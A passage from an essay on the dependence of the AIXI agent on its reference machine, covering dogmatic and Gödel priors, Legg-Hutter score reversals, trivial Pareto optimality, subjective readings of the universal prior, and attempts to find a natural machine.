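The history cancels out, so AIXI has the same belief in ν after a million steps as after one, whatever it has observed. It still learns, since observations change the weights of the environments inside ξ, and the same changes occur in ν. But no observation favours the world without the trap over the world with it, because the two differ only after an action the agent never takes.

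The remaining step is to compare the values of obeying and deviating. If the agent keeps to π, it can expect the same reward in ν as in ξ, so obeying is worth V_ξ^π(h). If it deviates, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so deviating is worth at most

(1/(1 + ε))·0 + (ε/(1 + ε))·1 = ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. This proves the theorem. For any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε above 0, there is a universal mixture ξ' such that the action π recommends is the only best action after every history in which the agent has obeyed π and V_ξ^π(h) is greater than ε.

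Leike's 2016 thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, reworks the proof by giving every environment a twin with the trap. The new prior moves all but a fraction ε of each environment's old weight to its twin. Evidence can shift belief from one pair to another, but not within a pair while the agent obeys. Unlike the 2015 proof, this one doesn't need the mixture to be in the class of environments, so it also covers Bayesian agents that consider a narrower class, as long as that class contains the twins.

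While AIXI obeys, it gives every possible next observation and reward the same probability as ξ would. As with the agent that never presses the button, nobody could detect a fault in its prior from the accuracy of its predictions.

The agent stops obeying the dogma only if it expects less than about ε in reward from obeying, because it then has little to lose by trying something else. Someone could bring this about by withholding rewards for long enough, but ε can be tiny. If ε is one in a million, an accidental reward of 1 every 100,000 steps is enough to keep the agent obedient, provided it expects these accidents to continue.

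### A slot machine and a guessing game

A two-armed bandit shows how much reward AIXI can lose this way. The left arm gives a reward of 0.4 on every pull, and the right arm gives 0.9. The dogma is "always pull left", and ε is 0.1. Suppose AIXI has pulled the left arm often enough to be practically sure that it will keep giving 0.4.

Obeying is then worth 0.4. AIXI's belief in ν is 1/1.1, or about 0.909, so pulling the right arm is worth at most 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091, even if the right arm gives a reward of 1 forever in every world without the trap. If AIXI were sure that the reward in those worlds is 0.9, a pull would be worth about 0.082. So AIXI pulls left, and after the next pull it makes the same comparison with the same numbers. Over 1,000 pulls it collects a total reward of 400, while the right arm would have given 900.

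Pulling the right arm once would be enough to correct AIXI's belief. Any deviation in ν leads to a reward of 0, so a reward of 0.9 would rule ν out. But under AIXI's prior, the expected reward from that pull is very low.

The left arm's reward of 0.4 is high enough to keep AIXI from trying the right arm, so the agent would do better if the left arm were worse. Suppose the left arm gave 0.05 and AIXI were sure that the right arm gives 0.9 in worlds without the trap. Pulling right would then be worth 0.082 and staying only 0.05, so AIXI would switch, discover that there is no trap, and receive 0.9 from then on.

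The theorem requires V_ξ^π(h) to exceed ε at every step, including the early ones, so the example starts after AIXI has learned what reward the left arm gives. If the left arm's expected reward under the original mixture is less than 0.1 at the start, ε has to be smaller. A small enough ε always exists for any finite number of steps, because there are only finitely many histories of that length and the dogma has a positive value after each of them.

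Leike and Hutter give a more embarrassing case from sequence prediction, a task that Solomonoff's method handles well. The agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each mistake, and the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. For example, if the sequence is all 1s, the policy might answer 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and so on. It earns 1/3 on average, which is far above a small ε, so AIXI follows it. Tossing a coin would earn 1/2 on average. If AIXI can see each bit after answering, it soon becomes almost certain that the next one will be 1, but it still answers 0 on two steps out of three.

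As an exception, AIXI does succeed at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward. When the dogma is about to give a wrong answer, such an agent expects no reward for obeying, so the theorem's condition fails. Leike and Hutter remark that this agent is too hedonistic for any threat of hell to deter it. The dogma works on other agents because they care about the future, which usually makes an agent more capable.

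The same construction can keep AIXI in any repeating cycle of situations that offers some expected reward. It also applies to Bayesian reinforcement learning agents in general, provided that their priors can be reweighted freely and their environments can contain traps. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to a lack of exploration, and say that adding an exploration component can alleviate it. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* used the dogmatic prior as its notable example of how AIXI can fail to reach optimal behaviour, and pointed to the same kind of remedy.

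### AIXI can imitate any computable policy

A dogmatic AIXI might not follow π forever, because the theorem allows it to stop once it expects almost no reward from continuing. Discounting makes this unimportant. If each reward counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, rewards after the first 90 steps carry less than 1% of the total weight. ε can be chosen small enough that AIXI follows π for at least 90 steps, whatever it observes. The two policies then act identically over those steps, so their values at the start differ by less than 0.01 in every environment, even those that no program can simulate.

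For any computable policy and any margin, however small, there is a universal mixture whose AIXI earns within that margin of what the policy earns in every environment. A stronger result holds when the agent's lifetime is finite. For any policy, there is then a universal mixture under which the policy's next action is the only best one, as long as the agent has followed the policy so far. This holds even for incomputable policies, because a program can store the relevant part of the policy as a finite table. Unlike the indifference prior, which makes all policies tie on a single machine, this result relies on a machine chosen to favor a given policy.

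### How scores reverse

A policy's Legg-Hutter score is its value in a universal mixture, so changing the mixture changes the score. Leike and Hutter prove three results about how much the score can change, each of which holds for every ε > 0.

| Start with | Then choose | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any measure Υ_ξ | A mixture ξ' for AIXI to plan with | This AIXI scores less than ε above the lowest possible score on Υ_ξ |
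| Any AIXI that plans with ξ and does not randomize | A measure Υ_ξ' | This AIXI scores at most ε on Υ_ξ', and the best policy scores at least 1 − ε |
| Any computable policy | A measure Υ_ξ' | This policy scores less than ε below the highest possible score on Υ_ξ' |

The result in the top row holds because a dogmatic AIXI can imitate a computable policy and so score almost as badly as any agent could. The lowest score belongs to a policy that minimizes reward. Scoring very low is exactly as hard as scoring very high, because swapping each reward r for 1 − r turns one task into the other. The minimizer is incomputable, but computable policies can come arbitrarily close to its score.

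On any single measure, every policy scores above 0 and below 1, because the class includes one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0, whatever the agent does. So even an agent that does "almost as badly as any agent could" scores above 0.

The proof for the middle row does not need a dogmatic prior. AIXI's policy takes some first action a. The proof uses an environment that gives the agent reward 0 forever if its first action is a, and reward 1 forever otherwise. A new mixture gives this environment weight 1 − ε and the original mixture weight ε. Under the new mixture, AIXI's policy scores at most ε because it earns nothing in the added environment, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε.

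If ε is 0.001, every policy that doesn't randomize scores either below 0.001 or above 0.999 on this measure, depending on its first action. AIXI scores below 0.001 because the measure was designed to penalize the first action AIXI takes. The proof uses no other fact about AIXI, so any policy with the same first action would also score below 0.001, including that of a very capable human. This result is therefore stronger evidence against the score as an absolute measure than against AIXI as an agent.

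The policy in the bottom row can be as simple as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter obtain this result from the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI itself does nothing for as long as rewards matter. Doing nothing therefore scores almost as high as AIXI, which has the highest possible score. That score may itself be low, because the prior makes every other action look disastrous without making inaction rewarding. A prior that puts at least 1 − ε of its weight on a single environment can make the score high in absolute terms. If that environment gives a reward of 1 forever to any agent that starts by doing nothing, then doing nothing scores at least 1 − ε.

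In the examination, any policy with the right first action does well, whatever it does afterwards. The dogmatic prior instead makes every action of the chosen policy the single best one, as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above ε.

Legg and Hutter had conceded that their measure of intelligence depends on the reference machine, and the theorems show that this dependence has essentially no limit. The agent that scores highest under one machine can score very near the minimum under another, even when both machines' priors satisfy every formal requirement on a universal prior.

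### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Hutter also proved, in 2002, that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This criterion needs no privileged machine, because it compares policies in each environment separately instead of averaging over environments. Leike and Hutter confirm that AIXI is Pareto optimal on every reference machine, but they also prove that every other policy is Pareto optimal, so the criterion doesn't distinguish AIXI from the rest.

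The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then another policy does at least as well as π in every environment and better in one. In that environment, there must be a history h that both policies could produce and after which they act differently, while future rewards still count.

Leike and Hutter define an environment they call a "buddy" of π. It replays the observations and rewards of h, whatever the agent does. After that, the reward is 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one π would take, and 0 forever if not. Both policies receive the same rewards during the replay, but only π receives any afterwards. So the rival does worse than π in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that it does at least as well in every environment.

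Suppose π always goes left, while the rival goes left twice and then right. The buddy environment replays the first two steps, then gives a reward of 1 on the third step and every later one if the agent goes left on the third. If each reward counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, the rewards from the third step onwards make up 0.95², or about 90%, of the total. π therefore leads by about 0.9 in value in this environment, however much better the rival does in others.

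The buddy environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It also has finitely many internal states, so Pareto optimality is just as trivial in much smaller classes of environments, as long as they include simple finite-state environments like this one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to stochastic policies by having the buddy environment reward an action that π takes with a higher probability than the rival policy does.

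AIXI's Pareto optimality is therefore no reason to prefer it, since a policy that repeats one action forever is Pareto optimal too. Dominitz and Manski start with a test that applies the same criterion to actions. The theorem implies that this test rules out no policy when it is applied to whole policies and all computable environments are allowed. To prefer one policy to another, one has to exclude some environments or weight them, and the weights again depend on the choice of reference machine.

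### The Gödel prior

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a third bad prior, which affects AIXItl, Hutter's version of AIXI with limits on program length and computation time. Each candidate program recommends actions and estimates how much reward its policy can expect. At each step, AIXItl runs all the programs it has accepted and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate. A program could win by overestimating its reward, so AIXItl accepts only programs that provably never do so. It finds them by going through all proofs up to a certain length in a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

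Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system such as Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Leike uses this result to build a new reference machine from an existing one, U. Before producing its output for step k, the new machine searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic for k steps of computation. If it found one, it would output a value of 2, which is impossible because values cannot exceed 1. If it finds none, it does what U would do.

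Peano arithmetic is consistent, as the theorem assumes, so the search never succeeds. The two machines then give the same output for every input, and AIXI is the same agent on both.

Peano arithmetic can prove that if the search for a contradiction in its axioms ever succeeded, no program would pass AIXItl's honesty test. A proof that some program passes would therefore also prove that the search never succeeds, and Peano arithmetic would have proved its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. AIXItl needs such a proof to accept a program, so it accepts none, however generous its limits on program length, computation time and proof length, and has no program to choose its actions.

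A stronger set of axioms would defeat this particular machine, but one could repeat the construction with a search for a contradiction in the stronger system. Unlike the indifference and dogmatic priors, which exploit what the reference machine computes, the Gödel prior changes no weights and exploits what a formal system can prove about the machine's description. AIXItl is vulnerable to both kinds of problem. Leike regards its formal system as "another point of failure" and the whole design as needlessly complicated, so the Gödel prior result counts mainly against one computable approximation of AIXI.

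### What "relative theory" means

Leike and Hutter compare these results with the known arguments for AIXI's optimality. Every policy is Pareto optimal, the maximal Legg-Hutter score depends on the machine, and Hutter's theorem that AIXI matches an agent that knows the environment doesn't cover all computable environments. They conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and independent of the machine, and that it is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

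"AIXI is the most intelligent agent" is an incomplete statement until someone names the reference machine, much as "the passenger is at rest" is incomplete until someone says whether that is relative to the train or the ground. But changing the reference machine can change which of two agents has the higher Legg-Hutter score, whereas physics has rules for converting measurements between frames of reference, so anyone who knows them can recover the same facts from either frame.

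Hutter wrote in 2005, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal." The 2016 thesis says that its results seriously challenge this claim, but it calls AIXI relative only until someone puts forward new arguments for its optimality.

Leike and Hutter can still treat AIXI as a "gold standard" if the phrase means an upper bound, because the theorems leave that bound intact on every reference machine. Someone who chooses a machine first, for reasons unrelated to the agents under test, still has a fixed scale with a known agent at the top. Legg and Hutter's proposal that intelligence simply is what the score measures is harder to defend, because many scores meet the definition and contradict each other.

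Readers of the paper have disagreed about how much it weakens the case for AIXI as a standard. The dogmatic prior proves that an agent may not recover from a bad universal prior. A predictor does recover, and it was reasonable to hope that an agent would too. The result therefore adds to the familiar point, which some readers have raised in response, that an agent with a bad prior makes bad decisions.

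Another reply is that the agent's behaviour is sensible. If AIXI is 91% sure that one wrong move means permanent ruin, it should stay put, and people reason the same way about an experiment that might destroy the world. Obeying is indeed the best policy in ξ', and the theorem depends on that. But no observation supports the 91%. It comes from the choice of reference machine, and a different choice would have attached the same belief to a different set of actions. AIXI cannot distinguish such a belief from a well-founded one.

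The problem differs from Pascal's mugging, to which some readers compare it. In that thought experiment, a stranger demands money and threatens harm so enormous that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. The obvious fix there is to ignore very small probabilities. That would not help AIXI here, because the trap has a high probability and rewards are limited to between 0 and 1. With a small ε, the fix would if anything make matters worse, because AIXI would ignore the world without the trap.

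The most serious reservation is that all the bad machines are contrived, with the dogma or the scrambling key built in on purpose. It seems unlikely that an ordinary programming language would favour worlds that punish every deviation from one foolish policy. The theorems prove that bad machines exist, but give no estimate of how common they are or how badly AIXI would do on a machine that was not designed to mislead it. The result about fixed agents does apply to an AIXI built on a sensible machine, but the measure on which that agent fails is also contrived. Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors should count as unnatural, and they offer their negative results as a guide in the search for a natural one.

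## The reference machine as background knowledge

Some researchers see no need to search for a natural machine. They hold that every learner has to start from assumptions and that the reference machine supplies AIXI's. On this view, AIXI depends on a reference machine because any theory of learning has to depend on some starting assumptions.

### Why a learner needs assumptions

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes a "Bayesian establishment view" that goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, rational people keep their degrees of belief consistent with one another and update them on evidence, but rationality doesn't determine which prior they start from. A prior expresses assumptions that work in some circumstances and fail in others, and nobody can justify it absolutely.

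Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example of why everyone needs such assumptions. An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number from 0 to 18. We have seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and exactly one in 19 of them turns 0 into 0, the same share as for every other answer. A learner that gave all functions equal weight would learn nothing about the output for 0 even if it saw the outputs for the other 18 numbers.

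Past success doesn't justify trusting simple guesses either. Expecting them to work on the next problem because they worked on earlier ones is also extrapolation, and the same counting argument applies to sequences of problems.

AIXI's assumptions are the weights it gives to environments. For sequence prediction, Sterkenburg presents a theorem that varying the universal machine produces the same set of universal predictors as varying the weights in the mixture, as long as the weights are computable. So choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior, which subjective Bayesians are used to doing.

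This reading requires giving up Hutter's claim that AIXI is "unbiased". The prior remains universal only in that it gives every environment in the class some positive weight. Sterkenburg argues that this property alone makes a universal predictor reliable, and that it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. A subjectivist can welcome this argument, because it allows the weights to be chosen to reflect background knowledge.

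### Solomonoff's case for a subjective machine

In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff calls subjectivity a necessary feature of the theory. Any universal machine gives a predictor that will eventually find every describable regularity in the data, so one can choose a machine that builds in whatever one already knows. If a plain machine needs 1,000 bits to describe the true probabilities and a machine with built-in functions for the subject needs 100, the upper bound on the predictor's total squared error is ten times lower with the second machine.

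Solomonoff also wanted the machine to change with experience. Suppose a system has to solve 100 prediction problems. Ideally it would look for one short code for all of them together, but that could take a very long time. Instead it solves the first problem with machine M and then replaces M with M′, which makes the same predictions on the second problem as M would after seeing both. M′ therefore contains everything the system learned from the first problem. After the second problem, the system replaces M′ with M″, and so on. The exact construction is very slow, but approximations are easy to find.

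Solomonoff compares such a system to a human infant. The infant is born ready to breathe air, respond to certain kinds of immune challenge, and learn whatever language the people around it speak. Experience then modifies and extends what it started with. Özkural (2015) writes in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* that Solomonoff found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information.

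The comparison with an infant works better for M′ than for M. An infant's built-in expectations are mostly right because natural selection worked on its ancestors, and M′ similarly gets its contents from a problem the system has solved. M has no such history. Solomonoff requires M to be universal, but a machine with a dogmatic prior also meets that requirement.

### Knowledge in the data, or a learned machine

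Rathmanner and Hutter suggest leaving the machine alone and putting prior knowledge in front of the data, so that the predictor treats it as something it has already observed. A predictor for medical cases, for example, would first read the medical literature and then the patient's file. Özkural makes a similar separation. If U₁ is a machine with much built-in knowledge and U is one with none, the knowledge can go into a memory bank m that U consults:

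P_U₁(x) = P_U(x | m)

In general this can hold only up to a constant factor, because U still gives some weight to programs that ignore the memory bank. A predictor loses only a limited number of bits from the difference. But a constant factor was enough to determine whether the agent in the first section pressed its button, so moving knowledge from the machine to a memory bank could change what an agent does.

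Sunehag and Hutter (2014), in *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World*, have the agent learn its reference machine. They accept that the initial choice is arbitrary, and they treat Occam's razor as an imperative instead of a claim about the world. The razor cannot be true on every machine, so the agent should find one on which it is true, meaning one where both the environment and good policies have short programs. Their iterative procedure generalises Expectation-Maximization, a statistical method that alternates between estimating missing data from a model and refitting the model to the completed data.

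If a robot's best policies for mazes all follow the left wall, for instance, the next machine might have a short instruction for that, and the robot would more quickly find new policies that use it. This cycle could also entrench a mistake, because each round shortens the program for the familiar method, and a robot that has never tried another method has no evidence that would shorten the program for that one.

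### A reply to the 2015 theorems

Defenders of AIXI have used the subjective reading to answer Leike and Hutter. They find the theorems natural, since a concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another. The choice of machine therefore encodes some knowledge, and AIXI's prior was never one of pure ignorance. They also think an agent can reasonably refuse an experiment it judges too risky. And because AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, people can correct its misconceptions by giving it a suitable record of interactions, instead of leaving it to discover what its actions do. They think this is the best one can expect of a general agent.

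"Knowledge" is too generous a word for what a reference machine encodes, because knowledge has to be true, and the definition of universality doesn't require a machine's assumptions to be good ones. A dogmatic prior, for example, can be constructed for any computable policy, including the one that gets only every third bit right.

The point about risk is harder to dismiss. I objected in the previous section that no observation supports AIXI's 91% belief in the trap. A subjectivist can reply that no observation supports any prior, including one that gives the trap almost no weight. That seems right to me, but the subjectivist then needs another way to tell a reasonable prior from a dogmatic one. The usual answer is that a reasonable prior expresses what somebody actually believes, and nobody believes that every deviation from "always pull left" brings permanent ruin. But this answer also counts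 against a machine copied from a textbook for convenience, because its weights for untried actions aren't anybody's considered opinion either.

It also matters when people choose their machines. Sterkenburg points out that if two people fix their machines first and then look at an ever longer sequence, the complexities they assign to it, divided by its length, converge. If they choose their machines after seeing the sequence, the probabilities they assign to it can differ by any factor. A subjectivist should therefore insist that people name their machine before they see the data or the agents. This rule would exclude the measure that Leike and Hutter built to penalise a particular AIXI's first action, but not the dogmatic prior, which can be designed without knowing anything about the data.

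### Which records can correct the agent

How far supplied data can correct a dogmatic AIXI is a matter of calculation. Let ν be the environment with the trap and ξ the original mixture, as before. After a history h, the odds of ν against ξ are

(1/ε) · ν(h)/ξ(h)

With ε = 0.1, the odds start at 10 to 1 in favour of the trap. A record changes these odds only if ν and ξ give it different probabilities, so a record of only obedient actions leaves the odds unchanged.

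Now suppose a teacher takes over the controls of the two-armed bandit, pulls the right arm once and receives 0.9. This rules out ν, and AIXI plans with ξ alone from then on. It makes no difference that the teacher chose the action, because AIXI updates only on which action came before which response.

An unsuccessful demonstration has the opposite effect. If the teacher deviates and gets no reward for three steps, ν predicted exactly that. If ξ gave each of those zero rewards a probability of 1/2, the odds in favor of ν rise by a factor of eight, to 80 to 1.

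Accounts of other agents' experience do not change AIXI's odds between ν and ξ. If AIXI keeps pulling the left arm while it reads reports or watches films of other agents who pulled the right arm and did well, it receives all of this as observations. As long as AIXI itself obeys the dogma, ν gives every observation the same probability as ξ does, so the odds stay at 10 to 1 however many true accounts it receives. Putting knowledge in front of the data, as Rathmanner and Hutter suggest, therefore helps against this dogma only if the added history includes actions by the agent itself that deviate from the dogma.

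A teacher can produce that history by deviating in the agent's real environment. If the trap exists, however, this puts the agent in it. A forged record avoids the danger, but it would remove the belief in the trap just as effectively if the belief were true. The correction is therefore no more reliable than the person who supplies the history.

One rewarded deviation is enough here because ν punishes all deviations alike. If each of nine untried arms might have its own trap, the teacher would have to pull all nine. Traps can also start late. Suppose the trap might become active at step 1, 2, 3 and so on, each starting time has half the weight of the one before, and the total odds are again 10 to 1. If the teacher deviates and earns a reward at each of the first ten steps, only traps that start later remain possible, and their odds are 10/2¹⁰, or about 0.01 to 1. Because the weights have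 a finite sum, a long enough record of rewarded deviations will bring the odds below any given level on any fixed machine. But someone who knows in advance that the record will have ten steps can build a machine on which the trap always starts at step 11.

No record at all can correct the indifference prior, because the key bits for later steps stay random.

### The agent and the score

A subjective prior suits an agent that has to decide what to do, because the agent needs only one set of beliefs and can act on them whether or not others share them. This defence of a subjective prior is weaker for the Legg-Hutter score, which is supposed to compare agents.

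If the reference machine contains background knowledge, someone has to choose whose knowledge to include. Suppose an examiner builds in Portuguese grammar. Environments that involve Portuguese become simpler and count for more in the score, so an agent that already speaks Portuguese gains an advantage over one that would have to learn it. The score then partly measures how closely an agent's knowledge resembles the examiner's, a cultural bias that Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to avoid.

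The examiner could give every agent the same history and score only the reward it receives afterwards. This reduces disagreements about environments that the history can distinguish. It does not settle how much weight to give environments where an action absent from the history leads to a trap.

Under the subjective reading, one can still rank agents relative to a stated machine, but there is a separate scale of intelligence for each machine, with its own AIXI at the top, rather than a single scale.

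### What a relative claim has to state

"AIXI is optimal" more precisely means "this policy is optimal for machine U, discount γ and utility u". That is, no other policy has a higher expected utility when the mixture built on U generates the responses to the policy's actions. For ordinary AIXI, u is the discounted sum of rewards. If u instead assigns a value to each whole history, it already determines how much late events count, so γ is not a separate choice.

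Some choices of u have no optimal policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action. If it does so at step t, it gets 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. The agent can always get slightly more by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

Hutter's early versions of AIXI avoid this problem by planning only a limited number of steps ahead, as if the agent would take no actions after that. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* objects that a utility function should judge everything that happens, including the later actions that this method leaves out.

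The utility function also has to cover histories that end. AIXI's class includes environments whose probabilities add up to less than 1, and one has to decide what the missing probability means. *Value Under Ignorance* has an example with a safe action and a risky one. If we halve the rewards to fit a scale from 0 to 1, the safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky action gives 1, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment produces nothing further. Each reward counts half as much as the one before.

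Always playing safe is worth 0.5. If the missing probability means death, with no reward afterwards, always taking the risk is worth only 1/3. If it means ignorance about how the history continues, an agent that assumes the worst continuation, and knows that no reward is ever below 0.5, values the risky policy at 2/3. Ignoring the missing probability and rescaling the rest makes the risky policy worth 1. So which policy is better depends on how we interpret the missing probability, even with the same machine, discount and rewards.

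The missing probability is usually read as a chance of dying, though *Value Under Ignorance* reports no strong argument that it tends to match that chance. The paper also finds that reading it as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. The two calculations agree if the lowest possible reward is 0.

Under the death reading, even the zero point of the reward scale matters. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, safety gives −0.5 and risk gives 0, but death still gives 0, so the risky policy becomes better. In an environment that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward would not change which policy is better.

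One could avoid the whole question by averaging only over environments whose probabilities add up to 1. Sterkenburg considers such a mixture more natural for prediction, since neither mixture is computable anyway. That makes the class of environments another choice. The complete list is longer than "U, γ and u" suggests:

| Choice | What can depend on it |
| --- | --- |
| Reference machine | Whether an untried action looks promising or ruinous |
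| Class of environments | Whether histories can end |
| Sets of actions and observations | What the agent can do, and what can count as evidence |
| Data supplied at the start | Whether the agent has already ruled out a trap |
| Utility, with a discount if it adds up rewards | Whether a threat about the distant future matters |
| Value of histories that end | Whether the agent takes the risky action above |
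| Rule for breaking ties | The agent's entire behaviour under the indifference prior |

Most of these choices are familiar from ordinary decision theory, where nobody expects an optimal decision without a stated goal. The reference machine stands out because its effects are hard to see. A designer can look at a discount rate and understand roughly what it does, but cannot tell by looking at a universal machine how much weight it gives to a particular trap.

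### An agreed machine and an oracle

In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues proposed a way to separate the knowledge from the machine. Everyone uses the same universal machine U, and each observer's knowledge goes on a second input tape, called an oracle, which programs can consult. They call the result the observer's information vantage point.

Information counts as accessible from a vantage point if a short string leads to it. A compressed file of *Hamlet* is shorter than the full text, but it requires a program that can unpack it. A command that downloads the play is shorter still, and the title is enough for someone who knows the play. Similarly, an observer who prefers another programming language can store its interpreter on the oracle tape. A program for U then needs only the interpreter's address, which might take a few dozen bits, instead of the interpreter itself, which takes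 many thousands.

Let q be the contents of the oracle tape, and let M^q(x) be the probability that U produces data starting with x when its program consists of coin tosses and it can consult q. A predictor's loss on x is the logarithm, to base 2, of 1 divided by the probability it gave to x. A predictor that gave the data a probability of 1/8 thus has a loss of 3 bits. The main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor, whose program is p:

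loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I + c

Here I is the number of bits by which access to p, in addition to q, would reduce the universal predictor's loss on x. The constant c depends only on U. The idea of the proof is that if p were on the oracle tape, the universal predictor could run it and do nearly as well as the rival. The rival's lead therefore cannot be much larger than the improvement from access to p.

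For example, a rival whose program contains the results of the next 1,000 coin tosses has a loss of 0, while M^q has a loss of about 1,000 bits. The theorem allows a lead of that size because p contains 1,000 bits of information about the data that q lacks. Adding a million random bits unrelated to the data to a rival's program would not increase the lead the theorem allows. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create information about the data from nothing. A rival can therefore beat M^q by a wide margin only if its program contains information about the data that the observer lacked.

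Treating the reference machine as background knowledge improves on the plain subjective reading. When two observers disagree, they can identify what is on one tape but missing from the other, and exchange it. A learner with only the knowledge of 1960 isn't at fault for doing worse than one with data from modern telescopes.

The choice of shared machine still affects c. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can choose U so that the constants in their results are small, but an eccentric U could make them large. The proposal therefore needs agreement on a reasonable U, although the requirements on U are much weaker than in the standard theory because U no longer has to contain anyone's knowledge.

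The theorem also limits only the prediction loss on data that actually arrive, and an agent's data contain no responses to actions it never took. Suppose the agreed machine were the dogmatic one from the previous section, on which the trap is 16 times as probable as its absence. Programs with and without the trap can consult the same oracle, so as long as the agent obeys, the odds stay at 16 to 1 whatever q contains, even a complete and accurate account of the world.

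## Attempts to find a natural reference machine

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a shared machine chosen by convention, but people could agree on a bad one. The dogmatic machine meets every formal requirement, so anyone who wants to exclude it needs a reason to call some machines more natural than others. Hutter put the search for natural machines on his 2009 list of open problems.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that intuition cannot settle which reference machine is natural. Suppose we have seen a run of zeros and want to guess the next bit. Zeros throughout are simpler than zeros followed by ones on a "natural" machine, but more complex on a "gruesome" one. (The name alludes to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.) Someone who uses the gruesome machine expects ones and considers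 that the simple guess. Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that predictions on the two machines converge as data come in, but an agent gets no data about actions it never tries.

### Machines that simulate one another

The physicist Markus Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other. Suppose U_nice is a simple universal machine and s is a string of a million coin tosses. A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its input starts with 0 and passes the rest of the input to U_nice if it starts with 1. U_bad is also universal, because it can run any program for U_nice with one extra bit. If coin tosses supply the program, U_nice prints s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000), while U_bad prints it with probability above 1/2.

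Müller noticed that U_bad, which most people would call the stranger machine, is also much harder to simulate. U_bad needs one bit to simulate U_nice, but U_nice needs about a million bits to simulate U_bad, because the simulation program has to contain s. If this holds generally, machines that simulate each other at random will rarely simulate the strange ones.

The random process starts with any universal machine and feeds it one random bit. After reading that bit, it behaves like a new machine. For example, U_bad turns into U_nice after reading a 1. The process then repeats this step with the new machine, always avoiding bits that lead to a machine that is no longer universal.

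Such a walk may settle into fixed long-run proportions, called a stationary distribution. Suppose there were only two machines, and U_nice turned into U_bad on one step in 1,000, while U_bad turned into U_nice on one step in two. In the long run, the walk would spend an average of 500 of every 501 steps at U_nice, wherever it started. Proportions like these for all universal machines would rank them without anyone having to choose. Averaging over the machines with these weights would also give each string a probability that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

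Müller proved that the walk over all universal machines has no stationary distribution. The proof uses an endless series of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, where Mᵢ reads i bits. If all of these bits are 0, Mᵢ turns into an ordinary universal machine, and this is why Mᵢ itself is universal. After any other i bits, it turns into the next machine in the series. So M₁ moves on to M₂ with probability 1/2, M₂ to M₃ with probability 3/4, and M₃ to M₄ with probability 7/8. The chance of moving on every time is

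1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that reaches M₁ therefore has at least a 28.9% chance of never coming back. Every universal machine can simulate every other, so the walk can reach M₁ from any machine. In the long run, the probability of finding the walk at any given machine falls to zero, so these probabilities cannot be used to rank the machines. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because each machine in the series mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

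One can exclude such series by considering fewer machines. Müller describes a set of machines that share a reset word, which turns any of them back into a chosen home machine. With an 8-bit word, the walk has a stationary distribution and spends at least 1/256 of its time at the home machine. But the ranking depends on the word and the home machine, and someone has to choose both.

Renaming is a more general obstacle. Suppose we exchange two outputs, a string s and a string of a million zeros, in any set of machines with a stationary distribution. The renamed machines simulate one another exactly as the originals did, so they also have a stationary distribution, with the probabilities of the two strings exchanged. The pattern of simulation therefore gives no reason to prefer the original set. Nor can we reject the renamed machines because describing the exchange requires spelling out s. For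 someone who uses them, s is simple and the string of a million zeros is complicated, so they could reject the original machines on the same grounds.

Müller points out that to measure the complexity of the state of a gas, we have to write the positions and velocities of its particles as a string, which we could do in many formats. Rathmanner and Hutter similarly consider agreeing on a natural machine equivalent to agreeing on a natural encoding. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. This goes further than the theorems, which leave open whether something outside the mathematics, such as physics, could favour one encoding.

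### Averaging over every machine

Even without natural weights, one could choose weights and average over all universal machines, hoping that their oddities cancel out. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies averages that give every universal machine a positive weight. The list of weights is called a hyperprior.

Young proves that these averages are exactly the ordinary universal mixtures. The easy half of the proof is that every average is such a mixture. Each machine's prior is a weighted sum of hypotheses, so an average of the priors is also a weighted sum, and every hypothesis keeps a positive weight.

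The other half shows that some hyperprior produces any universal mixture ξ we like. Let c be an average over all machines. Since c is itself one of the hypotheses in ξ, it has some weight there, say 0.001. Take away half of this weight, rescale what is left of ξ, and call the result ξ'. Then

ξ = 0.9995·ξ' + 0.0005·c

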